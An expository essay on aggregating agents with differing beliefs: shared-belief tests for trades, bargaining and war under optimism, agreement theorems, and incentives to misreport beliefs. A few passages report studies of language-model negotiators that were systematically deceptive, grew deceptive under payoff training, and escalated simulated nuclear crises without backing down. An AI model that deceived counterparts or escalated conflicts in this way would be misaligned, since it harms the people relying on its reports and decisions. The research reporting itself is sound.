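The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks an agent, and the first player's payoff is that agent's gain in that state. A shared belief that justifies the trade is a way of randomising over states that gives the first player a positive expected payoff whichever agent the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem, such a belief exists exactly when, for every way of randomising over agents, some state gives the first player a positive expected payoff. The probabilities placed on the agents are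 the weights.

An outsider can run the test without knowing the agents' beliefs, as long as their utilities are known and they are willing to trade. But the result depends on which states the outsider considers. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have a certain income of 2. They can swap it for a venture that pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and 4 to each in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so each expects 3 and wants the venture. It passes the test because someone who considered all three states equally likely would expect 2.33 for each of them, even though neither of them thinks state 3 is possible.

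Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that at least one of the two is completely wrong, so we have reason to doubt even what they agree on. They concede that we could make almost any bet pass by adding a remote state in which it brings everyone bliss. Qu (2020), in *Belief-consistent Pareto dominance*, prevents this by requiring the shared belief to match the agents' beliefs about any event on which they all agree. The shared belief must then give state 3 a probability of zero. Abigail would need state 1 to be more than 2/3 likely, and Bart would need state 2 to be more than 2/3 likely. These cannot both be true, so the venture fails.

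### When the group approves and a member walks out

Averaging creates a different problem when the agents can leave. Suppose Alice and Bob can fund a project that pays each of them 10 in state A and costs each of them 10 in state B. Alice thinks A has a probability of 0.9, Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.4, and both get 0 if they don't take part. At the averaged belief of 0.65, each agent's expected payoff is 6.5 − 3.5 = 3, so the group approves the project. But by their own beliefs, Alice expects 8 and Bob expects −2, so Bob leaves.

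None of the Pareto principles prevents this, because Alice and Bob don't agree about the project. Procedure (b) with equal weights would approve it too, since 8 − 2 is positive. But procedure (b) at least counts Bob's expected loss of 2, while averaging replaces it with a gain of 3 that he doesn't expect.

If the payoffs are in money, and both value each unit equally, Alice can pay Bob to stay. If he keeps the payment whatever happens, he needs at least 2, and she is willing to pay up to 8. If she can pay only out of the profits, so that he gets nothing in state B, he needs at least 2/0.4 = 5 in state A, and she is willing to pay up to 8/0.9, or about 8.9.

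In general, a fixed payment can satisfy everyone if and only if the agents' expected gains over their outside options, each calculated using that agent's own beliefs, add up to at least zero. When every agent gets the same payoffs from the project, this total equals the number of agents times the expected gain under the plain average of their beliefs. In the example, the total is 8 − 2 = 6, which equals 2 × 3. A group that judges such projects by the plain average therefore approves exactly those that a fixed payment could make acceptable to everyone.

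This no longer works if the group gives some forecasts more weight than others. Suppose Bob puts the probability of A at 0.05, so he expects to lose 9, and the group gives Alice's forecast 80% of the weight. The group then puts the probability at 0.73 and approves the project, but Alice's expected gain of 8 is too small to compensate Bob for his expected loss. She could instead take over his share of the profits and losses. She would then expect to gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 and could pay him a small fee, as long as she could afford to lose 20.

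The agents' payoffs may also differ. Suppose that in another project Alice loses 2 in state A and gains 10 in state B, while Bob gains 10 in state A and loses 8 in state B. With their original beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4 in state A, each expects −0.8 and both reject the project. At the averaged belief of 0.65, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 3.7, so the group goes ahead against both their wishes. No fixed payment can help because neither expects a gain to share. But the project makes a total profit of 8 in state A and 2 in state B, so if Alice and Bob agree to split the profit, both gain in either state, whatever they believe.

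Alice and Bob's shared rejection of the original terms is spurious in the same way as the two gentlemen's enthusiasm for the duel. Alice would refuse only if she thought A was more than 83% likely, and Bob only if he thought it was less than 44% likely, so no single belief could lead both to refuse. An observer may decide that such a refusal carries no moral weight, but it still ends the project if both are free to leave.

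An averaging decision-maker also has no reason of its own to arrange these payments. With equal weights, moving money from Alice to Bob leaves its total unchanged. To keep everyone in the agreement, we have to add a constraint that each agent expects, by its own beliefs, to do at least as well as it would outside. The group therefore still needs to know its members' separate beliefs, even if its objective leaves them out. Payments also don't help if Alice has no money, if Bob doesn't trust her to pay, or if he could lose something that money can't replace.

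Even with the constraint, refusing bets can make agreement impossible. If Alice and Bob could each get 22 elsewhere, both would accept the cake bet but reject an even split.

### Whether an arbiter may overrule a trade both sides want

Gilboa and colleagues argue for overruling some trades by comparing Ann and Bill's bet on the price of oil with an exchange of fruit. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob has the opposite taste, and they trade so that each gets only their favourite. The two trades have the same mathematical form, with prices above and below $100 in place of apples and bananas, but only the bet requires somebody to be wrong.

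Anyone who regards probability as just a degree of caring cannot draw this distinction. Gilboa and colleagues explicitly treat beliefs and desires as different things, and they have good reason to, because evidence can correct a belief but not a desire.

Mongin distrusts some agreements even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and another wants only the second, but both support the bridge on balance. Mongin thinks the observer shouldn't defer to their agreement. This seems to go too far for a theory of cooperation, because compromises often work by giving each side something that the other would rather avoid. It would also leave the observer to decide which effect is good.

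An arbiter who sets aside the parties' beliefs needs another belief to use instead. Mongin notes that one school of welfare economists, which respects shared preferences only once the uncertainty is gone, does not explain where the observer's own probabilities should come from. The shared-belief test partly avoids this problem because the arbiter need only show that no single belief could justify the trade, without deciding which belief is correct.

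Gilboa and colleagues suggest how a regulator could use their test, though they don't take a position on how far governments should regulate financial markets. Two institutions that wanted to make a large trade would have to produce a single belief under which both would gain. They find this most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money. If two pension funds bet against each other on the price of oil, the employees whose savings are in the losing fund lose money on a forecast they may never have seen. It is harder to justify stopping Ann and Bill from betting a dollar each, since both chose the risk and can afford to lose.

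Refusing to honour a bet also doesn't prevent it. Suppose Alice and Bob know that their robot will always halve the cake. Before it reveals the colour, they can sign a private contract under which Bob gives Alice his half if the cake is red and she gives him hers if it is green, which reproduces the bet exactly. A regulator may have the authority to cancel such a contract, but a robot that only divides the cake does not.

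## Agents that act separately and hold different beliefs about each other

A robot that acts for both Alice and Bob can compute what each of them expects and choose accordingly. Agents who act separately have to guess what the others want and believe, and how they will respond. Wrong guesses can shrink the gains from cooperation or lead to a fight that leaves everyone worse off.

### Bargaining between types

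Treutlein models a large number of agents who live too far apart to communicate or affect each other's actions. An agent's type consists of its values and the options open to it. Each agent knows its own type but not the others'. All the agents start from a common prior over types, and each updates it after learning its own type. Let $p(t'\mid t)$ be the probability that an agent of type $t$ gives to any other agent being of type $t'$, and let $\alpha_{t',t}$ be the utility that an agent of type $t'$ produces for an agent of type $t$. With $n$ agents, an agent of type $t$ expects

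$$EU_t(\alpha) = \alpha_{t,t} + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t'\mid t)\,\alpha_{t',t}.$$

The first term is what the agent contributes to its own goals, and the rest is what it expects the other agents to contribute. The formula assumes that contributions add up and that agents of the same type act alike. If there are three agents and two equally likely types, an agent expects two of the three to share its goals: itself and, on average, one of the others. With a billion agents, its own contribution hardly matters, so the total it expects depends almost entirely on its beliefs about the others.

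These agents cannot reward or punish one another, so if each treats the others' choices as independent of its own, each pursues its own goals. Treutlein instead considers agents who treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. For example, a program that faces an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to cooperate if it does. He proves that any outcome can be an equilibrium for such agents, given suitable beliefs about how their choices are correlated, if it leaves every type at least as well off as when everyone pursues their own goals. The Nash bargaining solution is one of these outcomes, but there are usually many others. The agents have to settle on the same one without communicating, and they lose some of the gains from cooperation if they settle on different weights.

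### How gains fall as belief in the other type falls

Suppose there are two equally common types. Each agent has one unit of resources, and spending $x$ units on a type's goals produces a utility of $\sqrt{x}$ for agents of that type. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent gives to another agent being of the other type. If all the agents spend a share $s$ on their own type's goals and $1-s$ on the other's, each agent expects the following from every other agent:

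$$(1-q)\sqrt{s} + q\sqrt{1-s}.$$

The best choice of $s$ raises this to $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$, compared with $1-q$ if everyone pursues their own goals. The table compares the result with Treutlein's second case, in which utility is the logarithm of the resources spent and each agent has $r$ units.

| Probability $q$ of the other type | Share given away (square root) | Gain (square root) | Share given away (logarithm) | Gain (logarithm, $r$ = 100) | Gain (logarithm, $r$ = 1 billion) |
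|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gain shrinks as $q$ falls because an agent expects fewer others to help it, and each of them gives less. For small $q$, the gain is about $q^2/2$. Treutlein derives the same formula for the gain, and his plots show the same steep fall, which Armstrong earlier called a "double decrease".

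With logarithmic utility, the share given away falls only in proportion to $q$. If an agent with a billion units gives away a tenth of them, the utility it produces for its own type falls from 20.7 to 20.6, and it produces 18.4 for the other type. Trade stops only when $q$ falls to about $1/r$. The case for cooperating with agents who probably don't exist or are very rare therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish.

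A rare type can still gain from trade. In another of Treutlein's examples, utilities again follow the square-root pattern, and agents of both types agree that any other agent has a 75% chance of being type 1. Without a compromise, type 1 expects 0.75 and type 2 expects 0.25. A version of the Nash solution that weights each type by its prior probability gives them about 0.92 and 0.39, which raises the rarer type's expected utility by more than half. The gains in the table fall because each type thinks most other agents are like itself.

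Disagreement about the colour of a cake had the opposite effect because it gave Alice and Bob a bet that both expected to win, whereas here each side doubts that the other is there to return the favour.

Doubts about whether others will reciprocate reduce the gain in the same way. Suppose each agent thinks that half of the others share its goals and would cooperate, but that only a third of the other half would. Cooperators with different goals then make up 1/6 of the others, and those with the same goals make up 1/2. This is the same ratio as for $q = 0.25$, so the gain falls from 41% to 5.4%.

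All these results rely on the common prior. Treutlein warns that dropping it could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely.

### When a threat meets the wrong belief

Agents built by different developers may have no common prior. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton points out that many priors may be reasonable, especially for an AI whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Beliefs about another agent's private information are also hard to check against experience. Clifton calls getting such agents to use compatible priors the "prior selection problem", and illustrates it with an example of a threat.

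Suppose a threatener demands resources from a target. The target loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. It doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself or is bluffing. If it thinks the commitment is real with probability $p$, it expects to lose $100p$ by refusing, so it gives in only if $p$ is above 0.2. (If bluffers make the same threat, hearing it doesn't change $p$.) A threatener who can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in, because carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for the threatener too. The outcome depends on the target's $p$ and on what the threatener thinks $p$ is.

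| Threatener's guess at the target's $p$ | Target's actual $p$ | What a threatener who can commit does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | threatens | target gives in and loses 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | threatens | target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | stays quiet | no threat |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | stays quiet | no threat |

In the second row, the target thinks it is probably calling a bluff, and the threatener thinks the target will accept its demand. Both choices are sensible given their beliefs, but together they lead to the worst outcome for both. If the two share a prior and know that they do, only the first and last rows are possible. The threatener then predicts the target's response correctly, so it never makes a threat it will have to carry out.

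A shared prior doesn't protect the target from extortion, since the target still loses 20 in the first row. The target would therefore like to be known as a sceptic, which gives it a reason to understate $p$ when the two sides try to agree on a value.

One commenter on the post objected that developers who can coordinate this closely could build one agent together. The commenter thought the problem was really about agents who don't know who their partner is. Clifton replied that developers with different goals might agree on a standard of fairness but still build separate agents, each able to punish the other for deviating. Another commenter added that developers may have time to agree on a few rules but not to cover every situation their agents could meet.

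Clifton's post also describes a problem that remains even if the agents share all their beliefs. Two players repeatedly play an uneven version of Chicken, a game in which both do badly if neither backs down. If they take turns backing down, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. They could instead get equal payoffs by playing one of these two outcomes twelve times for every seven of the other. Either pattern can be stable if each player punishes departures from it. But if one developer trains its agent to enforce turn-taking and another trains its agent to enforce equal payoffs, each agent may treat what the other considers fair as a violation.

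### Optimism about going to court

Agents who know exactly what the other side believes may still fail to agree if both are too confident. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, begins a review of this subject with a lawsuit. A plaintiff will win a payment of $J$ if the court finds for them, and the two sides will pay legal costs of $c_1$ and $c_2$ if they go to trial. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is $p_1$, and the defendant thinks it is $p_2$. If both care only about the average amount of money they end up with, no settlement satisfies both when

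$$p_1 - p_2 > \frac{c_1 + c_2}{J}.$$

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000, so the threshold is 0.2. If the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 80% and the defendant puts that chance at 50%, the plaintiff wants at least $70,000 and the defendant will pay at most $60,000, so they go to court. If the plaintiff's estimate is 65% instead, any settlement between $55,000 and $60,000 suits both.

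Yildiz notes that the trial in the first case is Pareto optimal by the parties' own beliefs. Like the cake bet, it is a gamble each expects to win, although together they spend $20,000 on it. When the parties also dislike risk, they sometimes sign a "high-low" contract before the trial. The defendant then pays an agreed high amount after losing or an agreed low amount after winning, so both sides can bet on the verdict without risking an extreme award.

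### Optimism about future bargaining

Optimism need not cause the same delay when the parties are optimistic about the share they will get in a later agreement, as Yildiz shows in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*. Two people want to divide a dollar that shrinks with each day of delay. Each day, one of them is picked at random to make an offer, which the other can accept or reject. Each is certain of being picked on every future day, and knows that the other is just as certain of being picked.

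Suppose the dollar is worth 70% as much after each day of delay, and tomorrow is the last day. Tomorrow's proposer can take everything, because the other person would get nothing by refusing. Each person expects to be that proposer, so each will accept no less than 70 cents today. Agreeing today would therefore take $1.40, so they wait, although they know that the delay will cost them 30 cents between them.

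Suppose they have four days instead of two. On the third day they would not agree, because each would expect to take everything on the fourth. On the second day, waiting for the fourth is worth only 0.7² = 49 cents per remaining dollar, so the proposer can offer 49 cents and keep 51. On the first day, each expects to be the proposer on the second, but 51 cents tomorrow is worth only about 36 cents today. Together they want less than a dollar, so they agree immediately.

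When people stay optimistic for more days, they agree earlier because each knows how stubborn the other will be later. A proposer who has to satisfy a confident opponent can keep only a little more than the opponent gets, so the chance to propose tomorrow is worth little, even to someone certain of getting it. Yildiz proves that two people agree at once if they stay optimistic for long enough and don't revise their beliefs along the way.

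A deadline can still cause a long wait if the dollar loses value slowly enough relative to the time left. If the dollar loses 5% a day and the last offer is nine days away, each person expects to take the whole dollar then, which is worth 63 cents today. They wait until the last day and lose 37% of the value. If the last offer is at least 14 days away, they agree immediately. The nine-day wait is inefficient even by their own beliefs, because both would prefer a contract that gave the whole dollar to whoever chance picked on the second day. Each would expect 95 cents from that contract. Two people who could commit to a joint policy would therefore at least bet sooner.

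Parties may also delay agreement because they expect evidence to settle the matter. An optimist who thinks the facts favour them expects the other side to learn this soon and accept worse terms. Yildiz explains in a further paper that both sides may then wait for the evidence to persuade the other, until they are learning too slowly for waiting to be worthwhile. In his review, he estimates that they can lose about 17% of what they are dividing this way. With three or more parties, constant optimism can also produce alternating periods of deadlock and agreement, but the delays become very short if the parties can make offers frequently.

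The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is optimistic about what it would get by leaving the negotiation. A plaintiff who expects to win in court doesn't need the defendant's agreement, so the defendant's stubbornness doesn't lower the value of waiting. Overconfidence about outside options is therefore the more serious obstacle to a joint policy.

### Wars between rational states

Countries can also be overconfident about their outside options. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of taking everything. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that. But if each is certain that it would win, each expects $80, and no division can satisfy both. With these costs, this happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances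 of winning add up to more than 1.4.

Fearon doesn't accept this as a complete explanation for war between rational states. He follows Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so each side's confidence must come from information that the other lacks. If they shared it, they would agree about the odds and find a deal, so there must also be a reason they don't share it. Fearon concludes that rational states can go to war either because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

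Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both sides' forces, and the Russians might have compromised if they had known what the Japanese knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it announced that its army was strong, since a weak Japan would have said the same. In 1914, German leaders similarly dismissed Russian warnings as bluster. Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing than announcements, but partly because they create a real risk of war.

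States can fight even if they agree about the odds. Suppose that two states are bargaining over $100, and both put A's chance of winning it all in a war at 50%. War would cost A $20 and B either $5 or $25, and only B knows which. B will therefore accept $45 if its cost is low and $25 if its cost is high. If A offers $45, B accepts in either case and A keeps $55. If A offers $25, it keeps $75 if B accepts and gets an expected $30 if B fights. A does better on average with the lower offer if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that B's cost is high. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer makes war less likely but costs A more.

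This can happen even if A and B start with a common prior about B's costs. In Clifton's example, a common prior ensured that the threatener never carried out a threat, because it could work out whether the target would give in. But if the target also had a secret, such as how much it would lose by giving in, the threatener could again misjudge whether it would give in.

Fearon's second mechanism doesn't require uncertainty. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and a war would cost each side $10. A would win a war today with 70% probability but expects its chance to fall to 30% by next year. A expects $60 from fighting today and B expects $20, so both prefer a permanent division that gives A $65 and B $35. But next year A will expect only $20 from a war, so B could cut A's share to just above $20. If B can't commit to the original division, A does better by attacking now.

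Neither mechanism quite describes the agents in Critch and Russell's model, whose different priors leave them disagreeing even after they have shared everything they know. Fearon accepts that complex questions can lead people with the same information to different conclusions, but he classes this as a limit on their rationality. If rational agents can have different priors, those priors offer a third explanation for rational war, and sharing secrets would not necessarily prevent such a war.

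AI agents may be able to make commitments that states cannot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that credibly commits to erasing any private information another party reveals to it, so that the other party can disclose it safely. It adds that the same ability can support extortion and brinkmanship. In Clifton's example, a threatener who could prove its commitment would be believed without the need for a prior, and the target would lose 20 every time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work on agents that can read or simulate each other's programs. It likewise reports that simulation can produce cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make agents worse off by enabling new threats.

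### Tests with AI agents

Recent experiments suggest that language models reach agreements easily but often misjudge what the other side wants. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate 160 deals, such as job offers and supply contracts. Each deal covered five issues, and each side had a secret table of how many points each result was worth to it. The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal. On average, they lost 20.5% of the points the two sides could have earned together. This loss is more informative than the share of Pareto optimal agreements, because an agreement can be very close to Pareto optimal without being counted in that share.

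Both sides wanted the same result on one of the five issues, yet 76.6% of the deals missed it. Choosing at random among the packages that both sides would accept would have done about as well on this issue. The models lost about as much value when they were told to be honest as when they were allowed to mislead, so deception wasn't the main cause.

After each negotiation, Li and colleagues asked the models what their partner cared about most. The models were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates of the lowest score the partner would accept were off by an average of 23 points out of 100, an error large enough to make them misjudge whether a deal was possible.

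The researchers then gave models the same transcripts but changed the models' own point tables. Models identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when their own table matched the partner's priorities, and 51.6% of the time when it was reversed. The evidence about the partner was identical in both cases, so the models' guesses were partly based on their own interests. In Treutlein's model, an agent that overestimates how many others share its goals expects to gain less from trade, so this bias could lead agents to underestimate the value of cooperation.

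In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models that bargained with private information were systematically dishonest, and their partners were mildly credulous. The dishonesty didn't get them better deals, yet training models to bargain for higher payoffs made them deceptive. These results are a bad sign for any joint policy that relies on agents' own reports of their beliefs.

Some failures are unrelated to an agent's beliefs about the other side. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 knew its own costs or values but still tried, in 13 negotiations, to accept a deal that would have lost it money. This happened in 8 of 90 negotiations under the most limited information, 5 of 90 under partial information and none of 90 under full information. Safeguards blocked all 13 deals. A developer can therefore use a simple check on each deal to stop an agent from accepting less than its outside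 option, at least where the value of that option is a known number.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested threats more directly. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

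In Clifton's example, a target that believes a threat gives in, so threats should be carried out less often when agents believe each other. Payne's models did not behave like that target. This may be partly because the models had hostile roles and their games were scored as wins and losses, so a model could lose by giving in. A common prior prevents disaster in Clifton's example only because the target would rather give in than suffer the threatened harm. Agreeing about the probabilities will not stop an agent from fighting if it regards backing down as the worst result.

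## Agreeing on beliefs first, and the incentive to misreport them

If Alice and Bob could agree on probabilities before choosing their weights, their robot could go back to maximising a sum of their objectives with fixed weights. A well-known theorem suggests that rational people can reach such agreement when they start from the same prior, but it doesn't apply when their priors differ. Agents may also prefer to hide their beliefs, because a robot with shifting weights sometimes rewards false reports.

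### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, even when they have seen quite different evidence.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and Alice gets heads while Bob gets tails. She now thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and he thinks it has a 1/3 chance. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

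To prove this, let $C$ be the set of states that remain possible given everything that is common knowledge. We can divide $C$ into pieces, one for each thing that Alice might have learned. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the event is 2/3, it must be 2/3 in every piece, so the prior probability of the event within $C$ is also 2/3. If it is common knowledge that Bob's probability is 1/3, then by the same argument the prior probability within $C$ is 1/3. They share a prior, so these two numbers must be equal, which is a contradiction.

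Common knowledge requires more than knowing each other's probabilities. Aumann gives an example where one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows both numbers. They can still disagree because the second person isn't sure that the first knows the 1/3. People also have to trust each other's reports, and they may need to exchange reports several times if they don't know how much evidence the other has.

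Exchanging probabilities in this way can do much better than averaging them. In the earlier urn example, the average stays at 10%, but once Alice and Bob hear each other's reports, both can work out that they drew two white balls.

This doesn't help with the cake, because Alice and Bob have no private evidence about its colour, only different priors. The proof requires the event to have a single prior probability within $C$, but here it has two, 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Aumann says that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ "innately". He notes that disagreements between people who respect each other might be evidence against Harsanyi's view of rational priors, but not conclusive evidence, since each may suspect the other of systematic biases.

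### What shared data can settle

Agents with different priors can still come to agree if they watch the same events for long enough. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem. If neither agent gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, both are certain that their forecasts of the entire future will eventually merge.

The earlier coin example shows why the condition matters. If Bob starts with a 10% probability that Alice is right about the coin, he raises it to 45% after 60 heads in 100 tosses, and to 99.96% after 300 heads in 500. If he starts out certain that the coin is fair, he never changes his mind, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

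Even if their forecasts merge, the agents may disagree about the facts that matter to them. Suppose Alice thinks a new drug is 90% likely to be safe and Bob thinks it is 10% likely. They read a long series of reports from one source. Both think there is a 90% chance that the source is reliable, so that each report is right 80% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is biased, so that each report is wrong 80% of the time. In the long run, 80% of the reports say that the drug is safe, so either the drug is safe and the source is reliable, or the drug is unsafe and the source is biased. Alice's odds for the first explanation are 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.1, so she is 98.8% sure that the drug is safe. Bob's odds are 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.1, so he thinks the drug is 50% likely to be safe. More reports won't change this, because both explanations make the reports equally likely.

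Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, prove a general version. Suppose two people start with different probabilities for some claim and then see the same infinite series of signals. If neither rules out any degree of reliability for the signals, they will never fully agree, and they can foresee this. They will eventually agree if both are sure that the signals are right more often than wrong.

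This also limits the effect of shifting weights. At the start, Alice thought there was an 82% chance that most reports would indicate the drug was safe, while Bob thought the chance was 18%. Her weight relative to his therefore rises by a factor of about 4.6 and then stops changing, although they still disagree about the drug.

Shared evidence can even create a disagreement. The following example is adapted from Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Alice and Bob toss a fair coin and consider the event that either the cake is red and the coin lands heads, or the cake is green and the coin lands tails. Both give this event a probability of 50%. If they see the coin land heads, Alice's probability rises to 90% and Bob's falls to 10%, though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

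### What agreement protocols achieve

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior need on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages to bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability $1-\delta$. Getting within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes roughly a thousand messages, however many states there are.

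*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a requirement on the agents' track records. The agents make a new prediction every day, discuss it, and then see the outcome. Each agent's forecasts must be calibrated, even on just the days when the other agent gave a particular forecast immediately before. For example, on days when Alice says 90% after Bob says 10%, the cake must be red 90% of the time. If Alice always says 90% and Bob always says 10%, they can't both meet this requirement, because the same cakes would have to be red both 90% and 10% of the time. Collina and colleagues prove that calibrated agents reach agreement about as quickly as Aaronson's do. But Alice and Bob can't build up a track record if they are dividing only one cake.

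*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to remove the assumption of a common prior without requiring a track record. Its stated bound for two agents grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and 30 yes-or-no questions give more than a billion states. The proof also assumes that while two agents disagree, one of them will eventually learn something new from their messages. This is false in the cake example, because Bob already knows that Alice will say 90% and she knows that he will say 10%. They can repeat these numbers forever without learning anything.

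Two papers from 2026 study agents who have different information but share a goal. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compare agents who exchange probabilities with agents who exchange only recommendations. In one of their examples, Alice's first clue makes option 1 70% likely to be right. Bob's clue lowers this to 55%, and Alice's second clue, which is uninformative until she knows his, lowers it to 45%. If they exchange probabilities, they choose option 2. If they exchange only recommendations, Bob repeats Alice's choice, she learns nothing about his clue, and they choose option 1. Exchanging only recommendations leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time in this setting.

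Shi and colleagues also had language models work together to get through a maze that each saw differently. Models that stated probabilities often did no better than models that only named a move. Correcting the stated probabilities for bias, using a method that learns from past reports and outcomes, consistently improved their results.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement can be nearly worthless. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a random digit and must name the last digit of the sum. A correct answer earns slightly more if it is 0. Each considers all ten answers equally likely, so both say 0 and have no reason to change their minds. They are right only 10% of the time, though they could always be right if one told the other their digit. The paper also gives an efficient method for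 finding a better communication protocol. If a short protocol exists, the method finds one whose length doesn't depend on the number of possible observations.

The method assumes that the agents know how their observations are related and receive the same reward. Shi and colleagues also study agents on the same side, who have nothing to gain by misleading each other. Alice and Bob, however, both want the cake, so each may gain by misleading the other.

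### Trading information for weight

Critch and Russell avoid the problem of reaching agreement by assuming that the discussion has ended and the agents already know each other's priors. They add in a footnote that it is enough for the agents to have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the decision-maker can't resolve.

Agents who haven't reached that point may have a reason to keep quiet about what they know. Suppose Bob has secretly seen that the cake is green. If he tells her, the robot halves the cake and he gets 20, but if he keeps quiet and she accepts the bet, he gets 30.

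Critch and Russell suggest that future work could let agents share information in exchange for more weight. For example, suppose only one of two bakeries is open, and the robot has time to visit only one. If it guesses, Alice and Bob each expect ½ × 20 = 10. Bob could find out which bakery is open, but the effort would reduce his payoff by 11. With equal weights he would end up with 20 − 11 = 9, which is less than 10, so he doesn't find out.

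Now suppose they agree that if the robot finds a cake at the bakery Bob names, his weight will rise to 2/3. Halving the cake then scores the same as giving him all of it, and the robot can break the tie by giving him all of it a third of the time. If Bob finds out which bakery is open, he expects ⅓ × 30 + ⅔ × 20 − 11 = 12.3, and Alice expects ⅔ × 20 = 13.3. Both do better than 10, and Bob also does better than the 11.7 he would expect from naming a bakery at random.

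This trade works because the information leads to more cake and the robot can check whether the information was right. The robot can't use such a trade to persuade Bob to reveal that he has seen a green cake. Bob already expects to get the whole cake, so any share the robot gives Alice leaves him worse off.

### How a false report pays

Theorem 3 tells the robot to use each agent's prior, but the robot may have to learn those priors by asking. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and each can report either their true belief or a 50% chance of each colour. The robot scores each division as before, but with the reported probabilities. (The equal starting weights don't affect the comparison, so we can leave them out.)

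| Reported chance of red (Alice, Bob) | Cake | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | red | 27 | 20 | 3 | all to Alice |
| 90%, 10% | green | 3 | 20 | 27 | all to Bob |
| 50%, 10% | red | 15 | 12 | 3 | all to Alice |
| 50%, 10% | green | 15 | 28 | 27 | half each |
| 90%, 50% | red | 27 | 28 | 15 | half each |
| 90%, 50% | green | 3 | 12 | 15 | all to Bob |
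| 50%, 50% | red or green | 15 | 20 | 15 | half each |

We have to use Alice's and Bob's true beliefs to calculate what they expect. If only Alice misreports, she gets all of a red cake and half of a green one, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob gets nothing if the cake is red and half if it is green, so he expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. If only Bob misreports, he expects 29 and Alice expects 18. If both misreport, the robot always halves the cake and each gets 20. If both are honest, each expects 27, as before.

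| | Bob reports 10% red | Bob reports 50% red |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50% red | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice does better by reporting 50%, whatever Bob reports, since 29 is more than 27 and 20 is more than 18. Bob is in the same position. If both reason this way, they lose the whole gain from the bet.

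Alice benefits from sounding less confident than she is, because she still easily wins the cake if it is red, and her objective loses less weight if it is green. If Bob is honest, any report between 20% and 55% would get her the same 29. The bet also fails if they can choose from a wider range of reports, because whenever the robot strictly prefers the bet to the other divisions, either Alice or Bob could get 29 by changing their report.

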